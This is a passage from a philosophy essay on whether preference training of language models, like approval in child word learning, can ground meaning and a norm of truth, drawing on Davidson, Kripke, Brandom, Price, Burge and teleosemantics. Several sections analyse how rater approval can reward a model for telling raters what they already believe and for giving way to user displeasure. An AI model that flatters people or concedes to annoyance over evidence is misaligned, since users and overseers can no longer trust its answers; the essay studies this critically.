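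Defenders can soften the claim in two ways. Davidson himself came to say that thoughtfulness is a matter of degree in a developing child. He was also relaxed about how people use the word "belief", writing in a 1991 message that "one can use words as one pleases", though he asked anyone who talks of thought before language to explain precisely what they mean (quoted in Hutto and Satne, 2018, *Demystifying Davidson*). Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, goes further and reads him as arguing only that nobody could ever confirm that a creature without language thinks. On that reading, the argument would not rule out thought in a two-year-old. But if it concerns only what observers can confirm, it no longer shows that other people's responses help to make words mean what they do, which is what made it useful for the parity reply.

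### Infants who follow a speaker's gaze

Researchers can also use Davidson's triangle more modestly, without his claim about beliefs. Brinck interprets triangulation as joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and are aware of doing so. Psychologists can test whether infants use joint attention to learn words.

Dare Baldwin did so in a series of experiments in the early 1990s, beginning with *Infants' Contribution to the Achievement of Joint Reference* (1991). Infants aged 16 to 19 months played with toys they had never seen before. In one condition, the experimenter waited until an infant was looking at a toy, looked at it too, and named it with an invented word. In the other, she waited until the infant was busy with one toy, then looked at a different one as she said the word. Later she asked the infant to find the toy with that name.

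Infants in the second condition generally did not choose their own toy, which they should have done if they simply linked a new word to whatever they were looking at when they heard it. Many looked up at the experimenter when she spoke and followed her gaze. The youngest avoided linking the word to their own toy but did not reliably link it to hers. By 18 or 19 months, infants tended to choose the toy she had been looking at.

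In *Infants' Reliance on a Social Criterion for Establishing Word–Object Relations* (1996), Baldwin and her colleagues tested whether a speaker's gaze helps infants learn a word merely by drawing their eyes to a toy, which they then link to the word. Infants of 18 to 20 months heard a new word while they were looking at a new toy. Some could see the speaker attending to the toy, while others heard the word from a speaker who was out of sight. Both groups looked at the toy, but only those who could see the speaker learned the word for it.

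These results fit Davidson's view better than Skinner's. The infants used another person's response to an object to work out what her word was for, and they did not need praise for saying it. But the experiments test how infants learn what a word already means to other people. Davidson claimed that without a second person there would be nothing for any word to mean, and no experiment with infants raised among other people could establish that. The infants also had to see the toy as a separate thing before they could follow a gaze to it. Tyler Burge, who explains how perception represents objects without appealing to a second person, can therefore accept all of Baldwin's findings. The findings also do not show that an infant of 18 months understands that the speaker might have got the name wrong.

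### Davidson on machines

Davidson applied his view to computers in "Turing's Test" (1990, reprinted in Davidson 2004, *Problems of Rationality*). The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that a computer should count as thinking if an interrogator who exchanged typed messages with it could not tell it from a person. Davidson simplified the test to one interrogator and one machine, and supposed that the machine gave sensible answers in good English.

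The interrogator can infer that the answers draw on knowledge of English and of the world, but she cannot tell whose knowledge it is. A programmer might have connected the words to things and then given the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. The answers would then have a meaning, but the machine wouldn't mean anything by them. Davidson's complaint was that the test shows the interrogator too little of the machine's outward behaviour, not that it relies on such behaviour. She needs to watch the machine respond to things she can also see, so that machine, interrogator and world form a triangle.

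Even this would not be enough, because "thought and meaning require a history of a particular sort". A machine with a camera might display "That's a dog" whenever a dog came into range, even if it had never encountered a dog before. Davidson compares it to a person who has met only "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't. That person's word "dog" applies to cogs, so he is mistaken when he uses it of a dog. In the next essay in the book, lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy answers questions in what sounds like English, but Davidson denies that it has thoughts, because it has never learned anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw the same conclusion about their network with lucky random weights. All three require a certain kind of history, though Davidson asks for past dealings with things and Coelho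 Mollo and Millière ask for a past process of selection.

Ludwig disagrees about the role of history. He argues that we find out which concepts somebody has by looking at what she can do now, not at how she became able to do it. On that view, a model's training might be evidence about what the model means, but could not by itself show that it means nothing.

Davidson saw no reason in principle why a computer could not think, but he doubted that the computers of his day did, partly because they knew too little. A computer could display the time of an Alitalia flight from Turin to London without knowing what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. This doubt applies much less to current language models, which can answer many questions about Turin, aeroplanes and the calendar. His requirements of a shared object and a history of dealing with such objects are harder for them to meet.

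### Whether a rater and a model share an object

Suppose a rater compares a model's answers about why lobsters turn red when boiled. The table shows this arrangement alongside others that are relevant to Davidson's conditions.

| Pair | What reaches both | Responses to each other | How they could settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and child | A table | Each responds to the other on the spot | They look again, once the child can talk |
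| Two lionesses | A gazelle | Each adjusts to the other during the hunt | They cannot, without language |
| Rater and text-only model | A text | The rater marks an answer, and training later changes the model | The rater can check, but the model has only her mark |
| User and model with a photograph | A photograph | Each replies to the other in conversation | Both can go back to the photograph |

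A defender of text-only models can appeal to the television example. The viewers respond to a flood through a screen, and lobsters may likewise be a common cause of the rater's verdict and, through the training text, of the model's answer. Davidson also allowed that a speaker need not have triangulated on everything she talks about. In a sentence that Verheggen quotes, he says it is enough that her history traces back "directly or indirectly, to triangular experiences". He also said that one can know a person through correspondence alone.

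But the viewers learned their first words in rooms with tables and other people, and later extended those words to distant floods. Davidson's "indirectly" describes a speaker who has already learned some words in this way. A text-only model has no experience of triangulation itself, only records of other people's. If those records were enough, his conditions would allow a speaker to mean something by its words even if none of them had ever been connected to an object it shared with somebody else. His remarks about dogs and computers suggest that he would have rejected that possibility.

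Ratings do not fill this gap, because they add a person who responds but not an object. Conversation with a model that accepts images as input comes closer, and a robot that learned words from people while handling things with them would come closer still. Triangulation therefore gives little support to either a critic who thinks that approval as such corrupts meaning or a defender who thinks that approval is enough. If Ludwig is right that one creature can do what Davidson thought required two, the defender also loses Davidson's reason for thinking that meaning needs social responses at all, though she could still say that such responses do no harm.

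On Verheggen's account, a solitary speaker could not have the idea of being wrong, because she would have the only say in any dispute. This points to a further difficulty with preference training, where the rater has the only say. If the rater marks down a true answer, the model cannot show her the facts, and the outcome for the model is the same as if she had been right. She might check the facts herself, or another rater might overrule her, but these corrections would take place among people, without the model.

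## The view that truth norms come from social practice

Some philosophers think speakers have a truth norm only because they hold each other to account, approving and criticising what others say in a suitably organised way. This view challenges the approval objection, which depends on the assumption that approval and truth are separate. If these philosophers are right, a critic of preference training has to explain what is wrong with the way raters endorse things, and cannot simply contrast what they endorse with what is true.

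### Seeming right and being right

Doubts about the solitary speaker go back to the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. His *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he feels a certain sensation. He cannot define "S" for anyone else, and nothing that others could observe goes with the sensation, so he has only his impression that today's sensation is the same as last week's. He could check a mistaken entry only against another such impression, which Wittgenstein compares to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Whatever seems right to the man is right, and that "only means that here we can't talk about 'right'". Wittgenstein concludes that the man has no standard at all, rather than one he can't apply reliably.

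Commentators disagree about whether the same difficulty affects somebody who has always lived alone but has words for stones and trees. Saul Kripke gave the best-known argument that it does in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

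x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have done has the same answer under plus and quus, but if you meant quus, you should now say 5. You might point to the instructions you learned, such as counting two heaps of marbles together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. You are disposed to say 125, but that concerns what you will say, not what you ought to say, and people are also disposed to make slips in long sums. Kripke finds no fact about a person, considered on her own, that makes it true that she means addition.

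His solution is to ask when people are entitled to say that somebody means addition. A teacher says it of a child once the child's answers agree with the teacher's often enough, and takes it back if the child starts giving 5 as the answer to large sums. These judgements matter in practice because a customer who asks for five apples relies on the grocer to count the same way, and would stop dealing with one who counted bizarrely. The community thus accepts or rejects the claim that someone follows a rule. Kripke thinks we can say it even of Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, provided that we apply our own community's tests to him.

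Kripke was describing when people accept one another as adding, not what makes a sum correct, so he explicitly rejected the theory that 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57 because most people give it. But his account leaves "correct" unexplained when everyone gives the same false answer, which is the case that matters most for preference training.

### Why a community should do better than one person

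Several philosophers soon asked why collective approval should amount to truth if individual approval does not. In "The Individual Strikes Back" (1984), Simon Blackburn pointed out that the sceptic's question also applies to a whole community. If nobody in it has yet added numbers above 57, everything its members have done so far fits both addition and quus. He compared a community's members to the successive moments of one person's life. If agreement between a person's past and present verdicts cannot create a standard, it is unclear why agreement between neighbours should.

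Paul Boghossian developed the point about error in "The Rule-Following Considerations" (1989). On a dark night, a cow may look so much like a horse that almost anyone who saw it would call it a horse. An account that equates correct use with what the community is disposed to say would have to count the cow as a horse. The same problem arises with the ten questions on which raters share a false belief.

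In "Wittgenstein on Following a Rule" (1984), John McDowell criticized Crispin Wright's 1980 argument that individuals can be judged by the community's verdict but the community itself has no further standard to meet. McDowell objected that a speaker who departs from the others would then merely be out of step with them. A soldier who marches out of step may deserve a reprimand, but he hasn't said anything false. McDowell accepted that language needs a community, but he denied that correctness could consist only in facts about who agrees with whom, described without mentioning meaning.

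All three objections apply to views that replace one final judge with a larger one. The American philosopher Robert Brandom and the Australian philosopher Huw Price each tried to explain truth norms through social practice without appealing to a final judge.

### Keeping score

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom starts from individual speakers who assess each other. He thinks it is a mistake to treat the community as a very large person whose verdicts cannot be wrong. In his terms, someone who makes a claim is committed to it and to what follows from it. Others may ask for her reasons, and she is entitled to the claim if she can defend it or if nobody has good grounds to challenge it. Each participant keeps a running score of what every speaker, including himself, is committed and entitled to. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

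Suppose Dan walks into a room where a red lamp is shining on a white ball and says, "That ball is red." Mia saw the ball earlier in daylight. On her score, Dan is now committed to saying that the ball is coloured and that it isn't white, whether or not he has thought about it. She may well count him as entitled to his claim, since he looked at the ball and had no reason to suspect the lamp, but she doesn't accept the claim herself.

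Mia can report Dan's remark in two ways. She can say, "Dan says that the ball is red," which gives his claim as he would put it. Or she can say, "Dan says of a white ball that it is red," which uses her own beliefs to identify what he is talking about and so gives both his view of the ball's color and hers. Dan can likewise report that Mia says of a red ball that it is white. In *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, a reply to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Brandom explains that every description of the facts belongs to some scorekeeper in this way. Each speaker distinguishes what is so from what people think is so, and nobody has a privileged position from which to make that distinction. If ten more people side with Dan, Mia has a reason to look again, but she may still count all eleven as mistaken.

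It is not obvious that a theory that begins with entitlement can ever reach claims about the ball. Wright (2010), in *Assertibilist Truth and Objective Content*, calls this the objectivity question. Whether a speaker may assert something depends on her situation and information, yet what she asserts usually says nothing about either. Brandom's answer uses incompatibility. Compare these claims:

- The ball is red.
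- I am entitled to say that the ball is red.
- Everyone here approves of saying that the ball is red.

Dan might make all three claims in the same circumstances. Suppose, though, that the ball is white and a lamp makes it look red in a way nobody present could have noticed. This is incompatible with the first claim but compatible with the other two. The first claim therefore differs in content from the others and is not about anyone's approval, even though speakers learned to make it in a practice of approving and challenging claims.

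A critic will ask who decides which claims are incompatible. If the community decides by habit, it is the final judge again. Brandom replies that scorekeepers can argue about this too. They all distinguish being correct from being thought correct, but they need not agree on where the difference lies in a particular case. This answers McDowell's complaint about being out of step, since a speaker who departs from everyone else can regard the others as wrong and argue with them. It doesn't fully answer Blackburn, because somebody who doubts that any of the speakers mean anything definite will have the same doubt about their scores. Brandom admits there is "lots of room for dispute" about whether his account provides enough objectivity for the mature natural sciences.

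He wants to explain how speakers give things such as the ball authority over whether their claims are correct. He does not think that people create the facts by talking. He says there were facts before there were speakers, including the fact that nobody was speaking.

### Speakers who never find fault with disagreement

Price gave his answer in "Truth as Convenient Friction" (2003) and defends it again in *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg* (2026). He was replying to the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought the distinction between truth and justification makes no difference to what anyone does. Rorty argued that someone who wants true beliefs will look at the same evidence and ask the same experts as someone who wants well-supported ones, so philosophers could do without the distinction.

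Price tests this by imagining people who lack a norm of truth and asking how they would behave. He distinguishes three norms that we apply to what people say:

- Sincerity: a speaker is at fault if she doesn't believe what she says.
- Justification: she is at fault if she believes it without adequate grounds.
- Truth: she is at fault if what she says is not so, however sincere and careful she was.

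His imaginary speakers, the Mo'ans, have the first two norms but not the third. They make only what he calls "merely opinionated assertions" (hence their name), which are like our remarks that begin "My own opinion is that".

Suppose Ada says that the last bus leaves at 9.00, because she read it on the timetable at the bus stop, and Ben says that it leaves at 9.30, because he read it on the bus company's website. Both are sincere and both have good grounds. If they were Mo'ans, each would note that the other held a different opinion and find nothing wrong with it, as diners do when they order different dishes. Speakers like us would assume that at least one of the two was mistaken, and so would have a reason to compare the date on the timetable with the date on the website. Price says that without this third norm a conversation would be "a mere roll call of individual opinion".

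Rorty objected that there could be no such people. If they never tried to correct one another or to get others to say the same thing, a translator would have no grounds for treating their noises as assertions. People can swap opinions without arguing about them only in a culture that already has plenty of real argument. Price thinks this objection helps his own case. If taking away the truth norm takes away assertion altogether, the norm makes an enormous difference to practice, which Rorty had denied.

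Rorty could still say, without mentioning truth, that the Mo'ans lack an interest in justifying themselves to each other. On his view, Ada and Ben compare their sources because each wants a claim that the other will accept. But that doesn't explain why they should want this when each is already justified. Price can say that they treat their disagreement as a sign that somebody is wrong, which seems the better explanation.

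His account also handles unanimity better than Kripke's does. Under the third norm, a statement is incorrect if things are not as it describes them, however many people accept it. A lone dissenter can therefore criticise everyone else on the same terms as they criticise her. The norm still applies when nobody dissents, though nobody then has occasion to use it. If everyone in the field mistakes Boghossian's cow for a horse, they are all wrong, even if nobody is close enough to see the mistake.

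### How approval could produce the norm

Davidson thought that a teacher could not give a learner the idea of error just by punishing or correcting them, and that it is "probably beyond our powers to tell" what else is needed. Price replies that Davidson was looking for an analysis of error in simpler terms, when he could have asked what early speakers had to do to set up a truth norm. Price suggests that they had to start commending speakers they agreed with and criticising speakers they disagreed with. Social animals already had praise and blame, so early speakers only had to put them to a new use.

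Price compares this with what the English philosopher Bernard Williams called an imaginary genealogy, a story about people who lack some concept. The story is meant to show what need the concept serves, and it doesn't have to be accurate history. Williams used one to explain why people value truthfulness, but he followed Davidson in thinking that truth itself was too basic to explain this way. Price sees no reason to exempt truth, since a story about what a concept does for people doesn't have to define the concept.

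Price's view supports the parity reply more directly than anything in Skinner or Davidson. If he is right, approval that follows agreement helped give people a standard of truth, so it can hardly be what keeps a speaker from the truth.

But rewarding agreement and punishing disagreement cannot be enough to create a norm of truth. Football supporters cheer people who wear their own club's colours and jeer at those who wear the other club's, yet nobody thinks a blue scarf is false. Price acknowledges that he needs an account of disagreement that doesn't already rely on the idea of saying something false, and he thinks Davidson's triangle of two creatures and a shared object supplies part of it. The football example suggests that the account is also missing something about the practice itself.

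### What a practice needs

One requirement is that verdicts be open to challenge. A person or committee whose verdict could not be wrong would be in the diarist's position. A verdict may be final for practical purposes and still be mistaken, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In an ordinary game, the scorer's ruling stands even when he has misjudged, but the players can say he got it wrong because they and the scorer are all trying to apply the same scoring rule. Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. In that game, a player could complain about a ruling but couldn't call it mistaken.

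Reasons must also affect how challenges turn out. Supporters of the blue club can drown out the others if they outnumber them, but that isn't evidence about scarves. Ada and Ben can settle their dispute by finding that the timetable is last year's, even if Ben is the less popular of the two. Brandom's notion of entitlement includes this role for reasons, because a speaker keeps or loses her entitlement according to the reasons she and others can give. Price's story about praise and blame needs a similar addition.

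The last requirement is that the learner must eventually be able to correct other people. A sniffer dog can make a mistake about a suitcase, and its handler can withhold a treat, but the dog never assesses the handler, so it is subject to the handler's standard without sharing it. Verheggen once considered the idea that a speaker with no concept of objectivity could still have a language if someone who had the concept gave her words their meaning. She later rejected it because a speaker who cannot herself tell correct uses from incorrect ones is hard to distinguish from an automaton. Defenders of teleosemantics would disagree, because they think an animal's state can misrepresent things even if the animal cannot notice the error. The requirement is therefore better understood as a condition for sharing in a truth norm than for being wrong at all.

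### Family talk and a one-way score

Imagine a four-year-old who says at dinner that whales are fish. Her brother says they aren't, because they breathe air. She points out that they live in the sea, and her father says seals spend most of their time there too. The next week she tells her grandfather that a whale is not a fish, and why. Her father's opinion counts for more than hers, and she may have given in partly to please him. But he gave her a reason she can use in arguments with other people, and one day with him. A parent who instead says "because I say so" gives no reason, and a child who heard nothing else would have less chance to learn the difference between being wrong and being in trouble.

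A rater's score in preference training gives the model much less information. The model's answer may contain good reasons that persuade the rater, so reasons can influence her decision. But her own reasons do not reach the model, because "answer A is better" has the same effect on training whether she checked an encyclopaedia or liked the tone. The model also never scores the rater. Habermas complained that Brandom's scorekeeper resembled a public judging a speaker rather than someone expected to answer the speaker. Brandom accepted this as largely fair, but pointed out that his speakers can also challenge one another. The complaint applies much better to the rater, who judges the answer without replying to it.

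Even if the raters correct one another and so share a truth norm, the model is like a pupil who gets marks back without comments. If she has only the marks to go on, she can't tell whether she is playing an ordinary game with a fallible scorer or a game of scorer's discretion, because the rulings might be the same in both.

### A model that argues with users

A finished chatbot talking to a user looks more like the child at dinner. It can ask for a reason, offer one, withdraw a claim and tell the user that she is mistaken. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, concludes from such behaviour that language models already take part in linguistic practice. He thinks they respond to norms, in that they adjust and repair what they say so that conversation can go on, but do not own them, which would mean treating their claims as commitments for which others can hold them to account.

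Leighton also explains why a model's concessions can mislead. When a user points out an error, a model tends to agree, apologise and give a correction because raters rewarded such replies during training. This may be less damaging than it sounds, since many children also say sorry because their parents insisted on it, and how a habit began doesn't settle what it responds to now. A fairer test would be to challenge a model twice, once with a good reason when its answer is false and once with mere annoyance when its answer is true. A model that gives way both times is responding to displeasure, while one that gives way only to the reason is behaving as a scorekeeper should.

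Letting the model argue with raters during training would not by itself stop the training from favouring the raters' opinions. In the earlier example, the raters are right about 90 questions and share a false belief about 10. Suppose they discuss each answer with the model before scoring it. A model that always gives the true answer and persuades them on 6 of the 10 earns 96 approvals, while one that tells them what they already believe never starts an argument and earns 100.

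The result changes if somebody else always argues for the true answer. The raters then correct the same 6 errors whatever the model says. A model that repeats their old opinions now earns 94 approvals, fewer than it would for true answers, and a model that predicts their new verdicts is wrong on only 4 questions. An open practice therefore helps most when people challenge the claims that everyone likes, and a learner who depends on approval has little reason to challenge them.

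A correction also lasts longer for the child than for the model. A model can use a user's objection for the rest of the conversation, but its weights normally don't change unless the company later trains it on that exchange. The four-year-old still remembers her father's point about seals when she next sees her grandfather.

### What a defender has to concede

People could challenge one another, give reasons and correct their teachers, and still be badly wrong. A guild of astrologers, for example, might dispute each other's forecasts, argue from elaborate tables and train apprentices who find mistakes in the tables, but never compare a forecast with what happened. If the guild forecast war in May and May was peaceful, outsiders could find out that the forecast was false, but the guild wouldn't count the peaceful May against it.

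For approval to support a truth norm, then, the reasons that count must include what people see and what happens when they act. Brandom's account includes this. If Mia switches off the red lamp and opens the curtains, Dan sees a white ball. He is now committed to the claim that the ball is red and to the claim that it is white, and by his own standards he has to give one up, even if nobody tells him to. Leighton also requires that observations, instrument readings and the success or failure of actions can defeat a claim. If I say that a train arrives at 3.00 and none has come by 3.15, I should take back what I said and check whether I misread the timetable.

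This supports much of the critic's case against preference training. The social practice explains why Dan ought to withdraw his claim when he sees a white ball, but he sees a white ball because the ball is white, not because of the practice. Even well-organised approval supports a truth norm only if some of the people involved check claims against what they observe and withdraw their approval when a claim turns out to be false.

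A defender of the parity reply who relies on Price also has to accept that a truth norm is not the same as referential grounding. Price separates two ideas that philosophers both call representation. One is tracking, as when a barometer's reading varies with the air pressure. The other is a word's or a state's place in a network of inferences and other uses. He thinks that in human language there may be no useful general relation between words and the world that we could call reference. If so, showing that a model shares in our truth norm would not show that its words have referential grounding. It would suggest that we were wrong to ask for such grounding, in the child's case as well as the model's. But the parity reply needs the child's "dog" to be about dogs, so its defenders cannot adopt Price's explanation of truth without deciding how to answer his doubt about reference.

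Another open question is who has to make the observations. Leighton applies his requirements to the practice as a whole, so a model could contribute to it while only people made the observations. This view has some merit. A woman blind from birth is right to insist to a sighted friend that ripe bananas are not blue, even though she relies on what other people have seen. But she has also found out for herself that she was wrong about something, for example when she reached for a cup that wasn't where she thought it was. A text-only model has only other people's accounts of such discoveries.

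## The counter-claim that children can check approval against the world

Critics of the parity reply point out that children get independent checks all the time, meaning evidence about whether someone used a word correctly that does not pass through another person's approval. For example, a child hears that her cup is on the table, reaches for it in the dark and touches bare wood. She has learned that what she heard was false without anyone correcting her. If the critics are right, approval can help a child learn a word without being what connects the word to its object, and a model that learns from ratings has no such checks.

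### Perceiving things before naming them

The American philosopher Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that creatures can perceive objects without any language. He starts from the fact that the light reaching the eye does not determine which object it came from. A round plate seen at an angle can cast the same image as an oval plate seen straight on. The visual system resolves this ambiguity with automatic processes that favour some possible causes over others, so a plate still looks round to a child walking past the table, although its image in her eye keeps changing shape. Psychologists call this a perceptual constancy, and people have similar constancies for size and colour.

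Burge uses constancies to separate perceiving from merely reacting. An amoeba responds to light, but biologists can explain its response by what happens at its surface, and they learn nothing more by asking whether it got anything right. The child's visual system keeps track of the plate, so it can be wrong about the plate. As Schwarz summarises Burge's view in *Review of Tyler Burge*, a perceiver needs no language and need not know what conditions something must meet to be the object it is.

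Burge's main targets include Quine and Davidson, who he thinks made perceiving depend on sophisticated abilities, such as a command of language or a grasp of the difference between appearance and reality, which infants and most animals lack. If Burge is right, the child in Davidson's example was already seeing the table before her teacher responded to it. But Burge also holds that vision by itself represents only a few kinds of attribute, such as shape, brightness and colour, and that representing something as a piano or a teacup takes further capacities. So a child may see a small, round, red thing and still have to learn what makes it an apple.

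Cojocariu makes a similar point. A child who learns "cat" has already watched, stroked and chased cats, so the word joins an existing connection to them, whereas a text-only model starts with the word. But Cojocariu thinks that the child's early connection has no content that could be accurate or inaccurate, while Burge thinks that having such content is essential to perception. A critic who argues that a child's perception can contradict what her caregiver says needs Burge's view, because only a state that can be accurate or inaccurate can contradict a statement.

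### States that guide a creature's own action

Other philosophers emphasise what a creature does with its internal states. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, two of the founders of teleosemantics, both explained what a state represents by how it contributes to successful behaviour, though in different ways.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske's theory says that a state represents a condition if evolution or learning recruited it both to indicate that condition and to cause a movement. Suppose a toddler has a state that occurs when an apple is near and makes her reach out. Reaching gets her the apple, so learning keeps the state. But the state also indicates the light the apple reflects, so Dretske faced the same distance problem that Davidson tried to solve with a second person. In 1986 Dretske proposed that the creature must be able to keep learning new ways to detect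 the same thing. The toddler first recognizes apples by sight, then by smell, and later by the crunch of someone biting one in the next room. No fixed list of sights, smells and sounds covers everything the state might come to respond to, but the apple is common to all of them.

Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete when the creature dies, because it can't learn any more. Dretske later stopped treating this kind of learning as necessary for having content. Children can still learn this way and a text-only model can't, because it encounters apples only through text.

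Millikan's theory focuses on the systems that use a representation, which she calls its consumers. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. The splash means danger because diving helped earlier beavers only when there was danger. It can keep that meaning even if many splashes are false alarms, as long as enough were real. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Millikan holds that a thing's history determines its function.

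Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, puts this approach into a general form:

- A state R leads to behaviour B.
- The purpose of B is to achieve an end E.
- R represents C, the condition that ensures that B achieves E.

When a hungry child sees an apple, the behaviour B is biting it, the result E is getting food, and the condition C is that an apple is there. For a model in preference training, B is its answer, E is the rater's approval, and C appears to be that the rater believes the answer. This is the approval objection in Papineau's terms, although he was not writing about language models.

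The scheme also applies to a child who says "apple" to please her father. Papineau lists social esteem among the possible aims of motives, and the child's remark wins it if her father thinks the thing is an apple. In that exchange, she is in the same position as the model, so the critic has to look at what else the child's state does for her.

Papineau discusses an example from Paul Pietroski in which imaginary creatures called kimu are hunted in a valley at dawn by predators called snorf. A mutation gives some kimu a new internal state that makes them approach red things, so they climb the hills towards the sunrise and escape. Papineau accepts that if the state does nothing else for the kimu, it represents the absence of snorf and not the colour red. But if the state also helped them find apples and avoid blood, redness would be what these activities had in common, and the state might then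 represent red.

The same mental state guides a child when she eats an apple, rolls it across the floor, packs it for a picnic or names it for her father. Of these actions, only naming can succeed just because her father believes the object is an apple. Critics' best theoretical argument is therefore that approval is one of many ends that a child's words and thoughts serve, but the only end that preference training rewards. Like the approval objection, this argument does not apply to training on task outcomes.

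### Whether success explains accuracy

Burge would not accept this use of practical success. He sees a "root mismatch" between being inaccurate and failing to do something biologically useful. Suppose an animal's predator detector goes off too often, and the extra running makes the animal stronger and more agile. The false alarms benefit the animal, but they still indicate a predator that isn't there. In Burge's view, natural selection favours useful responses, and accuracy is a different standard that biology cannot explain away.

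Papineau replies with the example of vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The eagle call makes other monkeys look up. Even if passing clouds cause most of these calls, the call is still for eagles, because looking up at a cloud achieves nothing. If false alarms bring some benefit, Papineau would say that the state has two functions, just as large earlobes might help an animal both hear and keep cool. Only the function of guiding behaviour towards its current goal determines what the state represents.

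That deals with the clouds, but it is less convincing about the exercise. Papineau has to choose which of the two functions determines content, and Burge can say that the choice already relies on an idea of accuracy.

This disagreement limits how critics can combine the theories. *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012) notes that Burge refuses to reduce representation even to teleological covariation, in which a state has the function of varying with something in the world. If Burge is right, Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from post-training fails whether or not the raters care about truth, but if the teleosemanticists are right, it matters a great deal whether training rewards truth or approval. A critic can use Burge to show that children perceive things before they name them, and Millikan to show that ratings select for the wrong thing, but she can't use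 both to explain what makes a state accurate.

### Beliefs and the success of acting on them

Success semantics keeps the connection between truth and success but does not require a history of selection. The idea goes back to the English philosopher Frank Ramsey's contribution to *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927). He imagined a chicken that has stopped eating a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. We might say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that their being poisonous is also what makes the belief true.

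J. T. Whyte extended this to all beliefs in 1990. On his account, a belief is true under whatever condition guarantees that acting on it will fulfil the desire behind the action, whichever desire that is. To take an example from Papineau, a fisherman who believes that there are lobsters in a bay sets his traps there and catches some if he is right, whether or not anyone agrees with him. Because the condition must guarantee success for any desire, the account also excludes the rival suggestion that his belief is really about what his neighbours think. A belief about their opinions would help him to impress them but not to catch lobsters.

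Whyte also needed to say what fulfils a desire. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* explains why it can't be just anything that makes the desire go away. A glass of sour milk can end hunger without encouraging anyone to drink sour milk again. Something that fulfils a desire should also make us more likely to repeat what we did. This is close to Skinner's idea of reinforcement, except that the reinforcement comes from what we drink and doesn't require a listener's approval.

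Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, concentrates on two problems. The first is that an action usually depends on several beliefs, so we can't tell from its success what any one of them is about. Defenders answer that each belief also contributes to many other actions, and that comparing those actions can isolate its contribution, much as several equations can give the value of one unknown. The second problem is that bad luck can make an action fail even when the beliefs behind it are true. I may be right that the biscuits are in the cupboard and that the cupboard is in the kitchen, and still fail to get any because somebody has locked the door.

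Whyte answered that people who act also believe that nothing stands in their way. Nanay thinks this answer fails on either of two readings. If Whyte means the belief people need before they will try, they may need to believe only that they have a chance, and having a chance does not guarantee success. If he means whatever extra belief would guarantee success, his theory is true by definition and explains nothing.

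Nanay keeps Ramsey's idea only for the simple states that directly guide movements. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that the revised versions fail too. When he discussed the chicken, Ramsey himself set aside beliefs that people express in words. So success semantics helps critics more with how a child reaches for an apple than with what her word "apple" means.

### What a burn adds

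Cojocariu gives the example of a child who learns the word "hot" by touching a stove. He says the pressure that shapes her use of the word "is not linguistic — it is the burn". A parent's frown might also stop her from touching the stove, but the frown depends on what the parent thinks. If the parent wrongly believes the stove is cold and tells her so, she will still burn her hand if she touches it, because the stove is hot.

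In another of his examples, settlers take a model trained on Earth text to Mars. Their surroundings soon change how they use words, and "outside" comes to suggest a lethal place. The model still generates advice to step outside for fresh air, and its associations change only when developers train it on text the settlers have written.

Cojocariu concludes that the model's states follow text about a world and not the world itself. This seems too strong, because a settler on Mars could correct the model during a conversation, and raters there would quickly mark down advice that was wrong for Mars. Approval would then be one way for facts about Mars to reach the model, though someone else would have to discover them first.

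### When a caregiver and a check disagree

A simple calculation shows that a young child's own checks can matter, even if they are poor and her caregivers know far more than she does.

A bowl holds equal numbers of real and wax apples. A father glances at one from across the room and says whether it is real, and he is right 90 per cent of the time. His daughter can sniff it, tap it or feel its weight, and each check is right 80 per cent of the time. Each person is as accurate with real apples as with wax ones, and their errors are independent.

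The father says that an apple is real. His daughter sniffs it, and it smells of wax. One of them must be right:

father right, sniff wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

father wrong, sniff right: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

The chance that he is right is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 per cent. She should still believe him. But suppose she also taps the apple and weighs it in her hand, and both checks go against him:

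father right, three checks wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0072

father wrong, three checks right: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0512

The chance that he is right is now about 12 per cent. Two contrary checks would have brought it down to 36 per cent. A learner can therefore have good reason to overrule a teacher who is more reliable than any one of her checks, provided she can check more than once and her checks don't all go wrong together.

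That condition matters because if she has a blocked nose and merely sniffs three times, the same fault may spoil every sniff, and three sniffs are then worth no more than one. The problem is worse if whatever misleads her father also misleads her. Out of 100 apples, he is wrong about 10. If she is always wrong about those 10 and about 10 others, they disagree only about the other 10, and he is right about all of them.

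| What the learner has | Chance that the caregiver is right |
|---|---|
| No check of her own | 90% |
| One contrary check | 69% |
| Three contrary checks with independent errors | 12% |
| Three contrary checks that always go wrong together | 69% |
| A contrary check, when whatever misleads the caregiver also misleads her | 100% |

Everyone might make some of the same errors. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, takes seriously the possibility that nothing has the colours we see, and that our experiences of colour all misrepresent things in the same way. If so, neither looking again nor asking a friend to look would ever reveal the mistake.

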